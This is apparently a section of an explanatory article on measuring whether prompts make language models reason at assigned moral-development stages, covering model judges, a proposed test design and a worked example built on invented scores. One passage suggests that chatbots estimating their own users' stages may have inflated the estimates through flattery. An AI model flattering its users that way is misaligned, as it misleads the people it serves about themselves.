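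The drop from 100 to 46 percent overstates how much worse the models did, because there is no correct answer for real people. Even the human raters were unanimous on only 23 of the 83 people. Kappa for pairs of human raters ranged from 0.49 to 0.81, so the models agreed with the human score about as well as the two raters at the bottom of that range agreed with each other.

Human raters also agreed much more closely on simulated people than on real ones. When two raters scored 46 of the simulated tests, their kappa was 0.927. The raters had noticed that the simulated answers were unusually consistent. The researchers then had Gemini rate each sentence separately. It rated sentences written for a simulated Stage 4 person at Stage 4 almost every time, whereas its ratings of real people's answers varied from one sentence to the next.

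This suggests that text written for an assigned stage somewhat exaggerates that stage. A real person at Stage 4 sometimes only wants to get home on time, but the simulated answers seldom leave out Stage 4 values. The simulator's instructions called for plain language and differentiated answers, so a crude prompt probably didn't cause the uniformity.

Models may also share an idea of what each stage sounds like. On the 46 tests that humans scored, the stage the raters agreed on matched the intended one only 65.2 percent of the time, though it was never off by more than half a stage. The best models matched the intended stage on all 46. They may be better at reading subtle clues than raters with basic training, or they may have learned the same stereotypes as the model that wrote the answers. If they learned the same stereotypes, a model judge is a poor check on how well a model performs a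 stage.

These results concern Kegan's stages and one simulator, and only one of the 23 descriptions was at Stage 2, so applying them to Kohlberg's stages is an inference. That inference is consistent with the exaggeration in Georg Lind's role-playing experiment. Such uniformity may help an experiment on whether Stage 4 reasons affect exam results, because it makes the contrast between conditions clear, but it is a fault if the model is supposed to stand in for an employee or a voter.

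Model judges can err in either direction. When models scored tests taken by real people, their average was 3.44, compared with 3.62 for the human raters. But when participants had their usual chatbot estimate their stage from past conversations, the average was 4.15, and the estimates were almost unrelated to the human scores. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the conversational format. The participants used various chatbots, each rating its own user, so flattery may also have raised the estimates.

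### A full test

A thorough check of prompts for Stages 2 to 5 can be fairly small. Suppose there are ten new dilemmas and five conditions, which are the four stages plus the matched neutral control. Each condition has three wordings, and the model argues for each side of every dilemma. This gives 10 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 300 answers. Human experts can judge that many, since the nine experts in *EMNLP* voted on 1,232 answers in each language.

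The experimenter should assign the side, for example by asking the model for the best case for reporting Derek and then, in a new conversation, the best case for keeping his secret. If the model chose freely, all the Stage 4 answers might favour reporting him, and scorers could start treating that choice as a sign of Stage 4. Assigning both sides also shows whether a prompt produces the intended stage of reasoning for only one verdict, as when a Stage 4 prompt produces Stage 4 reasons for reporting Derek but Stage 3 reasons for protecting him.

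At least one of the three wordings should share as few important words as possible with the others. The experimenter should report results for each wording as well as the average, because if a prompt works in only one wording, its effect comes from the phrasing. The neutral control needs three wordings too, or it will seem more stable than the stage prompts merely because it had fewer chances to vary.

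A ranking test on the same dilemmas can include meaningless items, as the Defining Issues Test does. For Helen's case, one might be "Is the normativity of a timesheet commensurate with its disclosure?" If such items gain points only under the Stage 5 prompt, the prompt has made the model rank items higher for sounding lofty. The experimenter can also mix a few paragraphs of similar nonsense into the answers to be scored. A human scorer or model judge that assigns them a stage needs more training.

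At least two people trained in Kohlberg's scoring should read all 300 answers in random order, without knowing the condition or each other's scores. Xiao and colleagues used random codes to hide the intended stage, but their raters knew when they were scoring real people. Mixing in some answers written by people would avoid this and show how the scorers treat ordinary prose. Scorers should assign single stages, or mark an answer as too thin to score. A model judge can score later, larger experiments if it agrees with the human scorers at each stage separately, because overall agreement could be high even if the judge recognised Stage 5 but only guessed at Stage 2.

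Passing all of these checks would show only that the prompt works on dilemmas. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, recommends tests close to the tasks that models perform in practice. Researchers who want to use a Stage 4 prompt in a workplace assistant could score the reasons the model gives when it drafts Helen's email to Derek.

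Success with a stage prompt is also weak evidence of how the model reasons without one. Ye and colleagues describe research in which the values a model expressed by default and those it expressed on instruction depended on partly different internal components.

### Reading the results

The numbers below are invented for an imaginary model that, without a stage prompt, mostly reasons at the conventional level, as five of the models in *EMNLP* did in English. The table has only one prompt for each level to keep it small, with 50 answers per prompt.

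| Intended level | Scored preconventional | Scored conventional | Scored postconventional | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional (1) | 30 | 16 | 4 | 1.48 |
| Conventional (2) | 4 | 38 | 8 | 2.08 |
| Postconventional (3) | 2 | 32 | 16 | 2.28 |
| Neutral control | 8 | 38 | 4 | 1.92 |

The hit rate is the share of answers scored at the intended level. The control has no intended level, so only the first three rows count:

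hit rate = (30 + 38 + 16) / 150 = 84 / 150 = 0.56

Cohen's kappa corrects this for the hits that would occur by chance. Each prompt produced a third of the 150 answers. If scores had nothing to do with prompts, a third of the answers at each scored level would match by luck, so the expected hit rate is 0.33:

kappa = (0.56 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.34

The prompts clearly had an effect, but they were far from reliable. The weighted kappa that Xiao and colleagues used would be 0.49 for this table, because most of the misses are only one level off. Experimenters should decide which version of kappa to report before seeing the results, since the weighted one makes the same prompts look better.

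The postconventional prompt raised the average level from 1.92 under the control to 2.28, a difference that would rarely arise by chance with 50 independent answers in each condition. But only 16 of the 50 answers under this prompt were postconventional, and 32 were still conventional, so the average alone would make the prompt look more successful than it was. If the model then did better on an exam, it would be wrong to credit postconventional reasoning, because two-thirds of the answers didn't contain any.

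A stage prompt's hit rate is hard to interpret without the neutral control. The conventional prompt had the highest hit rate of the three, 76 percent, but it may have had no effect, because the control also gave conventional answers 76 percent of the time (38 of 50). The preconventional prompt had a lower hit rate, 60 percent, but the control gave preconventional answers only 16 percent of the time, so this prompt had by far the largest effect.

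The hit rate also depends on the scorers. If two trained people agree on only 80 percent of the answers, even a perfect prompt will appear to miss fairly often, so a paper should report the agreement between scorers alongside the hit rate. Refusals and answers with too little reasoning to score should count as misses.

The next step would be to rewrite the postconventional prompt and test it again. The second test would need new dilemmas, because a prompt revised several times on the same ten may work only on those.
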